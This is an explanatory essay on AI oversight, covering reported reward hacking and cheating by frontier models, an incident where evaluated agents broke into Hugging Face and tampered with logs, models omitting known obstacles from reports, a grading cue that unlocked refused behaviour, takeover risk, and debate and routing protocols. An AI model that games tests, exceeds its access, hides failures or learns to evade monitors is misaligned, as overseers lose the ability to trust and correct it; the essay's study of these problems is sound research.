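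The UK's AI Security Institute came across such a task by accident, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In one cybersecurity run, a configuration error had made the task unsolvable, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation system. The five models tested cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of cybersecurity runs. The institute found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and concluded that training methods had a substantial influence.

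More recent figures vary widely between developers. The AI security company Gray Swan measured how often models cheated across 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, while Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A capable model therefore need not cheat often. But as Gray Swan points out, even a 0.8% rate matters over many tasks. At that rate, an agent with 100 independent opportunities to cheat would have about a 55% chance of doing so at least once.

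Wrongly accepted cheating also distorts measurements of what a model can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a person would need for the software tasks that a model completes half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). METR considered neither figure reliable.

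### Training against the cheating that people find

Penalising cheating whenever someone detects it reduces the cheating that is easy to find, but the selection effect still favours cheating that is hard to find. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of clumsy cheating and 10% of subtle cheating, and the developer trains only on the runs that pass. The ratio of subtle to clumsy cheating is then nine times higher in the training data than in the original runs. Total cheating can still fall a lot, since honest runs pass more often than runs with either kind of cheating.

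A low measured rate of misbehaviour is therefore hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, since this suggested that people would catch more serious problems too. It warned that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to evade detection (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*). A low rate could equally mean that the training worked. Developers need a check that was not used in training to tell which explanation is right.

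One place to look for the effects of this training is in models' reports to users. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's tests, but it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles it knew about when it described its work, according to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI had already shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, partly because the model did not accurately disclose its actions in some tests.

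Human evaluators are likely to reward a report that omits a known obstacle, because the omission can make unfinished work look finished. The published results show that a model can do very well on a test for cheating while getting worse at telling people what went wrong, but they don't show whether ratings of such reports caused the omissions.

### Whether the habit spreads

It matters whether a model that learns to exploit graders does so only when it is being graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the most faulty graded tasks they could find. The model cheated on many other graded tasks, but it behaved no worse than the ordinary version on safety tests that didn't involve grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers added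 a message saying it would be graded and made the grader visible, they could get it to do things it had otherwise refused.

This result is partly reassuring because the damage did not spread to everything the model did. But a model used in a company may encounter strong signs that its work is being scored, and the people who rely on that work may not know when the model is responding to those signs. The experiment used faulty automatic graders, so it doesn't show whether the damage from training on mistaken human ratings would spread in the same way.

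Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, drew much more alarming conclusions in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. His starting point, as Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026) summarises it, was that developers reward good results, and a system may learn that a good grade is easier to get than the result they wanted. His main example was an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for a way to beat the test. They also tampered with logs.

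Christiano told the audience that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The text that Christiano and Wiblin published defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals when people can no longer stop them. Christiano stressed that no quantitative model supports a particular number, but put the odds of a takeover at about even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Christiano hoped the risk would be much lower in practice. In September, Christiano had estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

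The evidence on cheating supports the first step of this argument, that training can reward systems for getting a good grade rather than doing good work. A takeover would require much more. Systems would have to pursue high scores well beyond their task, treat human control as an obstacle, and be able to overcome it. The Hugging Face incident shows that agents can go far outside a task to get a score. Qi and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt that this behaviour extends to ungraded work.

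Christiano's view of RLHF doesn't depend on the takeover estimate. In an interview before the lectures, reported in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano called the method "extremely difficult to scale" and expected it to break down at some point. Christiano also predicted that people would soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and would have to rely on AI systems to review other AI systems' work.

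## Giving evaluators AI assistance

People who can't follow an AI system's work may be able to check it with help from another AI system. Leike and colleagues proposed this in 2018, and researchers have since tried two designs. In one, an assistant helps the evaluator by criticising the output, finding evidence about it or suggesting an answer. In the other, called routing, an AI rater judges most items alone, and a person judges only those the AI rates with low confidence. A developer can also combine the two by giving people AI assistance with the items routed to them.

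### What a person has to add

If people answer 55% of a set of hard questions correctly on their own, and 70% with an assistant that is right 75% of the time, the assistant has clearly helped them. But a developer who simply accepted the assistant's answers would have got 75% right without needing the people. Both designs therefore have to do better than simply accepting the AI's answer.

Let a be the share of items on which the AI is right, x the share of its wrong answers that the evaluator corrects, and y the share of its right answers that the evaluator replaces with wrong ones. Then

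accuracy of the evaluator with the AI = a(1 − y) + (1 − a)x.

This is higher than a only if (1 − a)x is greater than ay, or

x / y > a / (1 − a).

When the AI is right 75% of the time, evaluators improve on its accuracy only if they correct its errors at more than three times the rate at which they change its right answers to wrong ones. The ratio must exceed nine when the AI is right 90% of the time, and 99 when it is right 99% of the time. An evaluator whose skills stay the same will therefore fail to improve on the AI's accuracy once the AI is accurate enough.

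### An early success and a second look at it

Bowman and colleagues ran an early test in 2022 with a design called "sandwiching", which Cotra had proposed the year before. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then try to get reliable answers from the model, and the researchers check those answers against the experts' judgment or an answer key.

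One group answered exam questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that includes many specialised subjects. Another group had five minutes to answer questions about a story of around 5,000 words, too long to read in that time. Participants could ask a chatbot anything.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
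| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the chatbot passed the test on both tasks, by about ten points. The experiment was small, though, with five people per task, and the results leave out the best performer in each group. Those two people had scored 84% and 89% without help, so they didn't fit a design that needs participants who know less than the model. Leaving them out also made it harder to see cases in which the chatbot didn't help. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which an evaluator of new work never would. When the group's combined confidence in an exam answer reached the maximum of 99%, the answer was right only 81% of the time.

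*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used the transcripts to examine how people had outperformed the chatbot. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they asked the chatbot nothing. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. This suggests that people did not outperform the chatbot by exposing its mistakes through careful questioning, since longer conversations might then have led to better answers.

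This suggests that participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the others. A rough calculation shows how much this could achieve. Someone who scores 57.2% on questions with four options may know 43% of the answers and guess the rest. If that person keeps the known answers and accepts the chatbot's answer to everything else, the score is

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.656 ≈ 0.80,

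which is more than the participants managed. The calculation is generous, because it assumes that the chatbot does as well on the questions the person can't answer as on the others. But it shows that a person and a chatbot can outperform both without anyone finding a flaw in the chatbot's reasoning. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

The transcripts don't prove that participants worked this way, because hard questions would lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers whatever strategy people used. Recchia and colleagues say only that the strategy may explain some of the gain, and they found no such pattern for the story questions, whose answers participants couldn't have known in advance. Some participants asked the chatbot for a quotation and then looked for it in the story, so the story questions are better evidence that an assistant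 can help people check an answer.

### Research that strengthened wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that most people would know too little to answer reliably. The topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (a constructed language). Each question had two possible answers.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5, and answered again. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model, when asked directly, was right on exactly three of each person's four. Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's answers. Half of them had also read arguments that a model had written for both answers, and they scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others. The arguments seemed to help when the model was wrong, although the researchers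 had not planned that comparison.

Participants reached the right answer 72 times on questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong when asked directly. In 20 of these conversations, the model had changed its answer. In another 40, participants noticed contradictions in its answers or worked out the right one by questioning it in different ways. Their success depended partly on the model being inconsistent, so errors would be harder to catch in a model that gave the same wrong answer however people asked.

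The second experiment gave people more time and let them search the web. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes on research. Half of the freelancers also received six questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

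People with these research questions scored 73% and people without them scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 75%. Another ten people, who researched the same topics without seeing any AI answer, scored 73%, but their individual scores ranged from 50% to 90%, so this small group gives only a rough comparison. People who had seen the model's answers were no more accurate than the model, even after hours of research.

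Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. One reported finding nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI was correct. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs.

Finding no contradiction is evidence that an answer is right, but it can be very weak evidence. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time. Non-experts who research its answers find nothing against 95% of the right ones, and nothing against 80% of the wrong ones because they don't know where to look. By Bayes' rule, finding nothing should raise their confidence only from 75% to 78%, while finding an apparent contradiction should lower it to 43%. Their average confidence in wrong answers should then fall to 0.8 × 78% + 0.2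 × 43%, or about 71%. People who judged the strength of their evidence correctly would therefore lose confidence in wrong answers on average, even though most of their searches found nothing. The participants gained confidence in wrong answers, so they were reading too much into what they found or failed to find.

GPT-4's research questions were little help in finding the contradictions. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 answered wrongly, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, a shorter version of the study, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) caution that the results apply to simple forms of assistance and that expert evaluators might show less bias.

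### A critic for computer code

A critic model gives the evaluator specific objections to check. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes a critic that OpenAI trained to review code written by ChatGPT.

Human feedback can be unreliable for training a critic too, because a contractor who can't find a bug may not be able to tell whether a critique of the code is right. OpenAI therefore had contractors add a subtle bug to a piece of code, describe it, and then rate several critiques of the edited code. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could easily see which critiques had caught it. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to train the critic.

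The critic caught many more planted bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors took about 50 minutes per review. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also found hundreds of errors in training data that human raters had marked as flawless. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' lower scores mainly to shorter reviews, but also to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of some bugs.

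The critic sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more imaginary ones, so the researchers added a setting that let them choose the balance. Contractors who started from the critic's draft reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic alone, and wrote more complete reviews than contractors without it. But they caught only about as many real bugs as the critic did, so they helped mostly by removing false alarms and did little to find bugs it had missed.

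That critic was a GPT-4-family model, and much more capable models have replaced it. AI systems also do more of the reviewing themselves. OpenAI's monitor, for example, reviews nearly all of the company's internal coding traffic. More recent studies therefore examine what a person can add to an AI reviewer that is already better than most people.

### Sending people only the uncertain items

Jain and colleagues studied this question with the 1,918 Gemini sentences that people had to check for accuracy. They trained an AI rater to split each sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, explain whether the quotations supported each claim, and give a verdict. The rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for the human majority vote.

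The AI rater checked each sentence up to 50 times. Its final verdict was the most common one, and its confidence was the share of attempts that agreed with that verdict. The researchers accepted the verdict when confidence was above 0.62 and used the human majority vote otherwise. This sent 280 sentences to people, who were right on 71.3% of them. The AI was right on only 60.5%. The gain from routing is the share of items sent to people multiplied by their advantage on those items:

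(280 / 1,918) × (71.3% − 60.5%) ≈ 1.6 percentage points.

Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%, so routing passed the test. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain.

The formula for x and y explains why it helped to keep people away from the other sentences. On the 280 uncertain ones, a person improves accuracy if they correct the AI's errors at just over 1.5 times the rate at which they spoil its right answers. On the remaining 1,638, the required ratio is about 12 because the AI was already right about 92% of the time.

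But routing also means that nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes. The AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, and the 280 sentences that people saw included only about 111 of these, so more than half of its errors went unchecked.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. The help could easily have failed, because people were already more accurate than the AI on those sentences. The researchers compared unassisted raters with nine groups that each saw different parts of the AI's work. The table shows three of the ten groups. The figure marked with an asterisk follows from the other two in its row.

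| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45%* | 69.8% |

On their own, the quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This was the only one of the nine forms of assistance that significantly raised overall accuracy. When reasoning and verdicts were added, people agreed with the AI more often whether or not it was right, and the harm from its wrong verdicts cancelled most of the benefit from its right ones. Accepting an AI assistant's answer when it is wrong is called over-reliance.

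People also over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict and a confidence score without any reasoning. When they saw only the verdict, their accuracy on cases the AI got wrong fell by less, and that drop could have been due to chance. This over-reliance occurred even though all the raters with assistance had read warnings that the AI's information could be misleading. In a separate test, offering to double people's hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy did not reduce over-reliance.

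One likely reason is that a verdict lets people finish without weighing the evidence themselves. Someone who sees only quotations still has to decide whether they support the sentence. The quotations may also be sound when the verdict is wrong, because the AI can find the right web page and misread it. The software checked that each quotation matched the search results word for word, but there was no comparable check on the AI's reasoning.

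In a further round, the researchers gave the quotations to a larger group and took majority votes. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, the study's best result and 3.6 points above the AI alone. About three-quarters of the remaining errors were confident mistakes by the AI that no person had seen.

Some of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% probably came from practice, because people who had taken part before could join the further round. When the researchers later compared practised raters with and without help, the quotations made no significant difference. Unassisted raters were now right on 74.1% of the uncertain sentences, up from 67.3%. Showing people everything, including verdicts and confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. With routing, overall accuracy was 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with quotations.

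Experienced raters may have learned to find the same evidence on their own, which would leave the assistant little to add. Less able raters may also have been less likely to return. In either case, assistance that helps beginners may be useless or harmful a few months later, so a developer would need to keep testing it.

### A test on nine kinds of question

Evaluators do more than check facts. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,886 items from nine sources, including logic puzzles, questions about long stories, graduate-level science and facts that people could look up, and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers also collected answers from 420 people, who spent about three minutes on each item.

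The researchers left out one set of factual questions because the AI got 98.3% of them right. They used 40% of the remaining items to set the routing rules and tested the rules on the other 952. On those items, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, a majority vote of people was right 49.9% of the time, and the best routing rules reached 69.3%.

A gain of 0.4 points is about four more correct answers. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the true gain could be zero or somewhat larger than 0.4 points. Giving people assistance did not raise the best result further.

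People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect rule for choosing which items to send to people could have raised accuracy by only about nine percentage points over the AI alone. The rules actually used achieved less than a twentieth of that gain, because the AI's confidence predicted poorly where people would do better.

The AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the confidence score is useless. Xu and colleagues got about 0.8 on a mixed set of questions but about 0.5 on the deception tasks. The problem was worst in transcripts of agents that may have been secretly carrying out a harmful side task, where the AI was confident but misjudged about 40% of cases. A router that relies on confidence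 would rarely send such cases to a person.

Even with a useful confidence score, routing items to people helps only if people are more likely than the AI to be right on those items. Questions the AI is unsure about may be just as hard for people. On the 122 test items where the AI was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, while individual people were right 28.4% of the time.

They then showed people the AI's two most likely answers to these items, with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own. People improved from 43.5% to 60.9% on items the AI had answered correctly. On items it had answered wrongly, they went from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they were not very good at telling right suggestions from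 wrong ones.

Unlike the fact-checkers, who did worse on the AI's errors when they saw its verdicts, people in this study did no worse. But they had already been wrong on four-fifths of those items, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

### Why the two studies differ

The two studies differ mainly in how well people did on the items where the AI was least sure. The human figures in this table are majority votes without assistance.

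| | Checking sentences | Nine sources |
|---|---|---|
| AI, all test items | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| People, all test items | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| AI, least confident items | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| People, least confident items | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| Gain from routing | 1.6 points | 0.4 points |

In the study by Jain and colleagues, the AI's accuracy fell steeply as its confidence dropped, while people's accuracy fell less. People were therefore more accurate than the AI on the items where it was least confident, and routing gave them those items. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people remained slightly less accurate than the AI even on its least confident items.

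The type of task probably accounts for much of this. A non-expert can often settle a doubtful factual claim by reading a web page, but can't learn organic chemistry in three minutes. On the nine-source study's 180 test questions about facts that people could look up, routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%. This 1.6-point gain is the same as in the sentence-checking study. The exact match is a coincidence, because the gain comes from only three questions, but it suggests that routing suits this kind of work.

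The two studies also differed in calibration, meaning how closely confidence matches accuracy. The sentence-checking study measured how often repeated checks agreed, on a single task the researchers had trained the model to do. The nine-source study used a general model's stated confidence and adjusted it using the 40% of items set aside. It also used those items to set its thresholds, so its result doesn't have the slight upward bias of the earlier one.

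The raters also differed in experience. Those in the sentence-checking study did the same task dozens of times after a tutorial, while those in the nine-source study moved between stories, puzzles and chemistry. Raters in the nine-source study could also use other AI tools for research, which may have led some of them to the same mistakes as GPT-5-mini. None of them received evidence without a suggested answer, so the study doesn't show whether that design, the most successful in the earlier study, would work on other tasks.

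People and AI did make different kinds of errors, and a better router might use those differences. When an assistant posing as a tutor tried to manipulate its user, people noticed social tricks, such as steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the AI detected suspicious links. Among the factual questions, the 12 that people got right and the AI got wrong all needed only one search. Xu and colleagues suggest routing items to people by type instead of by the AI's confidence, but they have not tested this, and some of the differences rest on very few examples.

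### Catching the assistant's mistakes

An AI assistant can make evaluators more accurate by persuading them when it is right or by helping them notice when it is wrong. A developer could get the benefit of persuasion without evaluators by accepting the assistant's answers, so evaluators add something the AI couldn't provide alone only when they notice its mistakes.

In the nine-source study, assistance raised individual accuracy on the least confident items by about ten points. People improved by 17.4 points on the 46 items where the AI was right and by 5.3 points on the 76 where it was wrong. About two-thirds of the total improvement therefore came from people agreeing with the AI when it was right. In the sentence-checking study, quotations similarly brought a clear improvement where the AI was right and a small, uncertain one where it was wrong. People shown quotations still helped, because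 they remained able to overrule the AI on nearly two-thirds of its errors. They lost much of that ability when the screen showed verdicts.

Jain and colleagues give reasons to keep people involved even if AI raters become more accurate. A system in training may learn to exploit an AI rater's weaknesses, and a capable AI rater might deliberately sabotage the ratings. Human values also change, and an AI system can't be expected to predict them in entirely new situations. The first two reasons apply only if people still object to the AI rater's wrong ratings. An evaluator who accepts most of them would let exploited or sabotaged ratings into the training data as human judgements.

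Overall accuracy can hide how often assisted evaluators miss the assistant's errors, so developers need to measure this separately. To do so, they need items on which they know the assistant is wrong. For code, planted bugs can provide such items. For other work, developers need experts who can recognise the assistant's errors. Jain and colleagues expect reliable expert labels to become harder to collect as AI systems improve.

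## Dividing the task and staging debates

An assistant's report on a long piece of work can be nearly as hard to judge as the work itself. Researchers have therefore designed methods in which a person judges only small pieces, while AI systems do most of the dividing and checking. This makes each judgement easier, but the verdict on the whole depends on getting the small judgements right.

Suppose an AI system calculates in 64 steps whether a footbridge will hold a crowd. Step 41 converts a load from kilonewtons to newtons by multiplying by 100 instead of 1,000. The load comes out ten times too small, and the system wrongly concludes that the bridge is safe. An evaluator has fifteen minutes and can check each step in three, but checking all 64 would take more than three hours.

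### Amplification, reward modelling and debate

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed iterated amplification in 2018. Beth Barnes, who led early experiments on debate, explained the procedure on the podcast AXRP in 2021. A model first learns to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then does a larger task by passing parts of it to copies of the model, and a second model learns to imitate the whole team. Repeating this produces models that imitate larger and larger teams.

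For the bridge, the first model learns to check single steps. The person then checks eight-step calculations by sending each step to a copy of the model, and accepts a calculation if all eight copies approve. A second model learns to give the same verdicts by itself. The person can now split the 64 steps into eight blocks and send each to a copy of the second model. The copy that receives steps 41 to 48 reports a fault, so the person rejects the calculation after reading eight short reports.

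Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in the same year, trains the helpers by RLHF instead of imitation. As Recchia and colleagues describe it, models that predict human preferences give feedback to other models, and more capable reward models then help train more powerful systems. The developer might first train an assistant to check single steps, using a person's ratings of its reports. With its help, the person can rate reports on blocks of eight steps, and those ratings train a second assistant. When the second assistant finds the fault in steps 41 to 48, the person gives the bridge calculation a low rating, which helps train the system that writes the calculations. These assistants may find better ways to check a block than the person would, but they may also learn to write reports that only look thorough.

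In debate, two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Irving and colleagues proposed training the systems by having them play this game against each other. In the bridge example, one debater defends the calculation and the other attacks it. The attacker accepts the result of step 32 and says that the fault comes later, which leaves steps 33 to 64 in dispute. Five more halvings narrow the dispute to step 41, and the judge spends three minutes on that step. A calculation with a million steps would need 20 halvings.

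Real disputes are less tidy, but they can narrow in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one system writes a large code change and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value, and the dispute narrows to a single call to a software library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can check which version the company runs without understanding the rest of the code.

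### What the evaluator has to get right

These methods assume that a person can judge one piece of a task without seeing the whole. This works well for arithmetic, but checking a step such as "use the safety factor that applies to crowded footbridges" may take an engineer's training or an hour with the building regulations. If a step uses a soil measurement that the evaluator never saw, the evaluator can confirm the arithmetic but not the measurement.

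Some pieces are hard to judge however small they are, such as deciding how relevant one experiment is to whether a new AI system is scheming. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, existing methods rely on one person being able to give a clear and correct answer for each piece. Dividing the task still helps if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but the paper describes how often this is true in safety research as an open question.

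Checkers also have to make few errors on the pieces. In the amplification example, if they wrongly reject 1% of sound steps, independently of each other, they will reject 47% of sound 64-step calculations (1 − 0.99^64). A debate judge checks only one step, so the error rate would stay at 1% if that step were chosen at random.

But the debaters choose which step the judge checks. If the judge has a misconception about one kind of step, a dishonest debater can put the argument's flaw in a step of that kind, or attack a correct step that the judge will think is wrong. A debater can also steer the dispute towards a step that takes too long to check when time is short, or one that depends on evidence the judge can't see. A low average error rate is therefore not enough if the debaters can find the steps the judge gets wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) accordingly states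 its guarantees for conversations with a single AI system in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

Debate also assumes that the opponent can show the judge the flaw in a false claim. But an expert may be right to distrust a conclusion without being able to explain why in terms a layperson can verify, or the explanation may take longer than the judge has. The evidence may also be gone. If an agent discarded the error message from a failed installation, an opponent who knows about the failure may be unable to prove it.

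### Flaws that neither debater can find

Sometimes the opponent knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the flaw. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on experiments in which people played both the debaters and the judges. Dishonest debaters were often evasive or changed the meaning of what they had said, so the researchers gave the debates a fixed structure and added cross-examination. For AI debaters, cross-examination means saving a copy of the system that made a statement, so that the opponent can question the copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't tailor its answers to that part.

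They had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. Such an argument is long and contains a small number of flaws, and neither debater knows where they are. A simple example uses factorisation. Suppose a debater claims that 8,051 has no factors other than 1 and itself, and supports this with two smaller claims:

- 8,051 has no factor from 2 to 45.
- 8,051 has no factor from 46 to 89.

If both claims were true, 8,051 would be prime, because any composite number of this size has a factor below 90. An opponent can find 83 in the second range and win. The opponent could not do this if the debate were about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that was far too large for anyone to factor in 2020. A quick test proves that RSA-2048 is composite without revealing its factors, so the opponent would know that one of the two claims is false but would have to factor the number to say which.

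At each stage, the opponent could guess which half contains the flaw. In a 64-step argument with one flaw, guessing would find the flaw in an average of one debate in 64. With 20 halvings, it would succeed about once in a million debates. In almost every debate, the judge would check a step, find it correct and side with the dishonest debater.

The judge can't distrust an argument whenever the opponent claims there is a flaw but can't find it, because a dishonest opponent can make the same claim about a sound proof. Barnes and Christiano don't expect the factorisation example to defeat debate, since a judge might learn that mistakes in the proof of the quick test would be much easier to find than the factors. But they built obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string.

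In their recipe, the debater picks a relevant claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and supports the answer, then repeats this with further claims. If the answer is wrong and ten such claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is only 1 in 1,024. The argument then almost certainly contains a false claim, but the debater doesn't know which one it is and doesn't need to.

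The honest arguments were demanding for the judge too. One had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. At the ends of its branches, the debaters' largest disagreement was over whether a claim was about 100% or 96% likely to be true. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident of such a claim, a requirement Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable.

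They concluded that debate can support only arguments that are small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that they are wrong only if they contain many flaws. They expected amplification to have the same limitation. If a person divided the search for a number's factors among helpers, each helper might report finding none in its range, and the combined answer would be that the number has none.

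In an early reply, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) removed the repeated division. They proved that an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. But the debaters have to write out the full argument in a form that people could judge, so this works only when the argument is short enough to write out.

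### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues' 2025 protocol keeps the repeated division but doesn't require the opponent to find the flaw. One system, the prover, gives an answer and breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely the claims are to be true. Each round works as follows:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
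2. The prover divides the current claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The protocol works out what these probabilities imply for the current claim. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains points in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses points.
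5. The prover picks a subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly, and this verdict replaces the estimator's probabilities in the scoring. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if its answer agrees with the estimator's initial view.

Suppose both systems know that the bridge calculation reaches the wrong conclusion, but neither knows which of its 64 steps is wrong. The prover defends the calculation anyway and divides it into eight blocks. The estimator says exactly one block is faulty and each has a 7/8 chance of being sound. The prover picks a block and divides it into eight steps, and the estimator gives each step a 63/64 chance of being sound. The prover then picks a step and says this probability is too low, and the judge checks the step.

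If the step is sound, the prover gains 1/64. If it is the false one, the prover loses 63/64. The average is

63/64 × 1/64 − 1/64 × 63/64 = 0.

The dishonest prover therefore gains nothing on average, even though the estimator never found the flaw. In ordinary debate, the prover would have won with the same argument 63 times out of 64.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover strategy, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward close to what it earns from correct answers, with only moderately more computation. An honest prover can earn a minimum reward whatever the estimator does. If the estimator gives false probabilities, it must eventually either switch to accurate ones, which creates an inconsistency, or face the human judge. Rewards grow each round, so the prover's gain at that point outweighs its earlier losses. With suitable training and under the conditions below,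 the prover should answer almost all questions correctly.

The honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and it must be able to find a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε,

P(the conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε.

Suppose eight of twelve studies support a drug, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. Two of the eight would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion. If two are wrong but nobody knows which, each of the eight has a 1/4 chance of being wrong while the conclusion is certainly wrong, so ρ is 4. In the bridge calculation, one faulty block is enough to make the conclusion wrong. Each of the eight blocks can then have only a 1/8 chance of being wrong even though the conclusion is certainly wrong, so ρ is 8, the number of blocks.

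This matters because unstable arguments produce a very weak training signal. Suppose all 64 steps were sound but the estimator, as before, flagged one as faulty. The honest prover would gain only 1/64 per debate and the dishonest one would average zero, so telling them apart would take many debates. With four subclaims per round, five rounds and a ρ of 2, a useful signal would take on the order of 2^5 = 32 debates, compared with 4^5 = 1,024 if the opponent guessed where the flaw was.

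An honest prover with only unstable arguments can lose even if both systems have identified its answer as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety, because the protocol can't distinguish true conclusions from false ones when the arguments for them are unstable. The July 2026 version of their paper corrects an error in the original main theorem, which defined stability using conditional probabilities. The corrected definition uses the probability that each subclaim, taken by itself, is wrong.

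The theorem has other limits. It shows that a suitable estimator exists, but the procedure used in the proof can't be run in practice because it requires the right answers. The bound on the estimator's computation also grows very quickly with the number of subclaims per round. Most importantly, the theorem assumes that the person's final judgement is correct, so a judge who believed the false rule about divisors would still reward a prover that relied on it.

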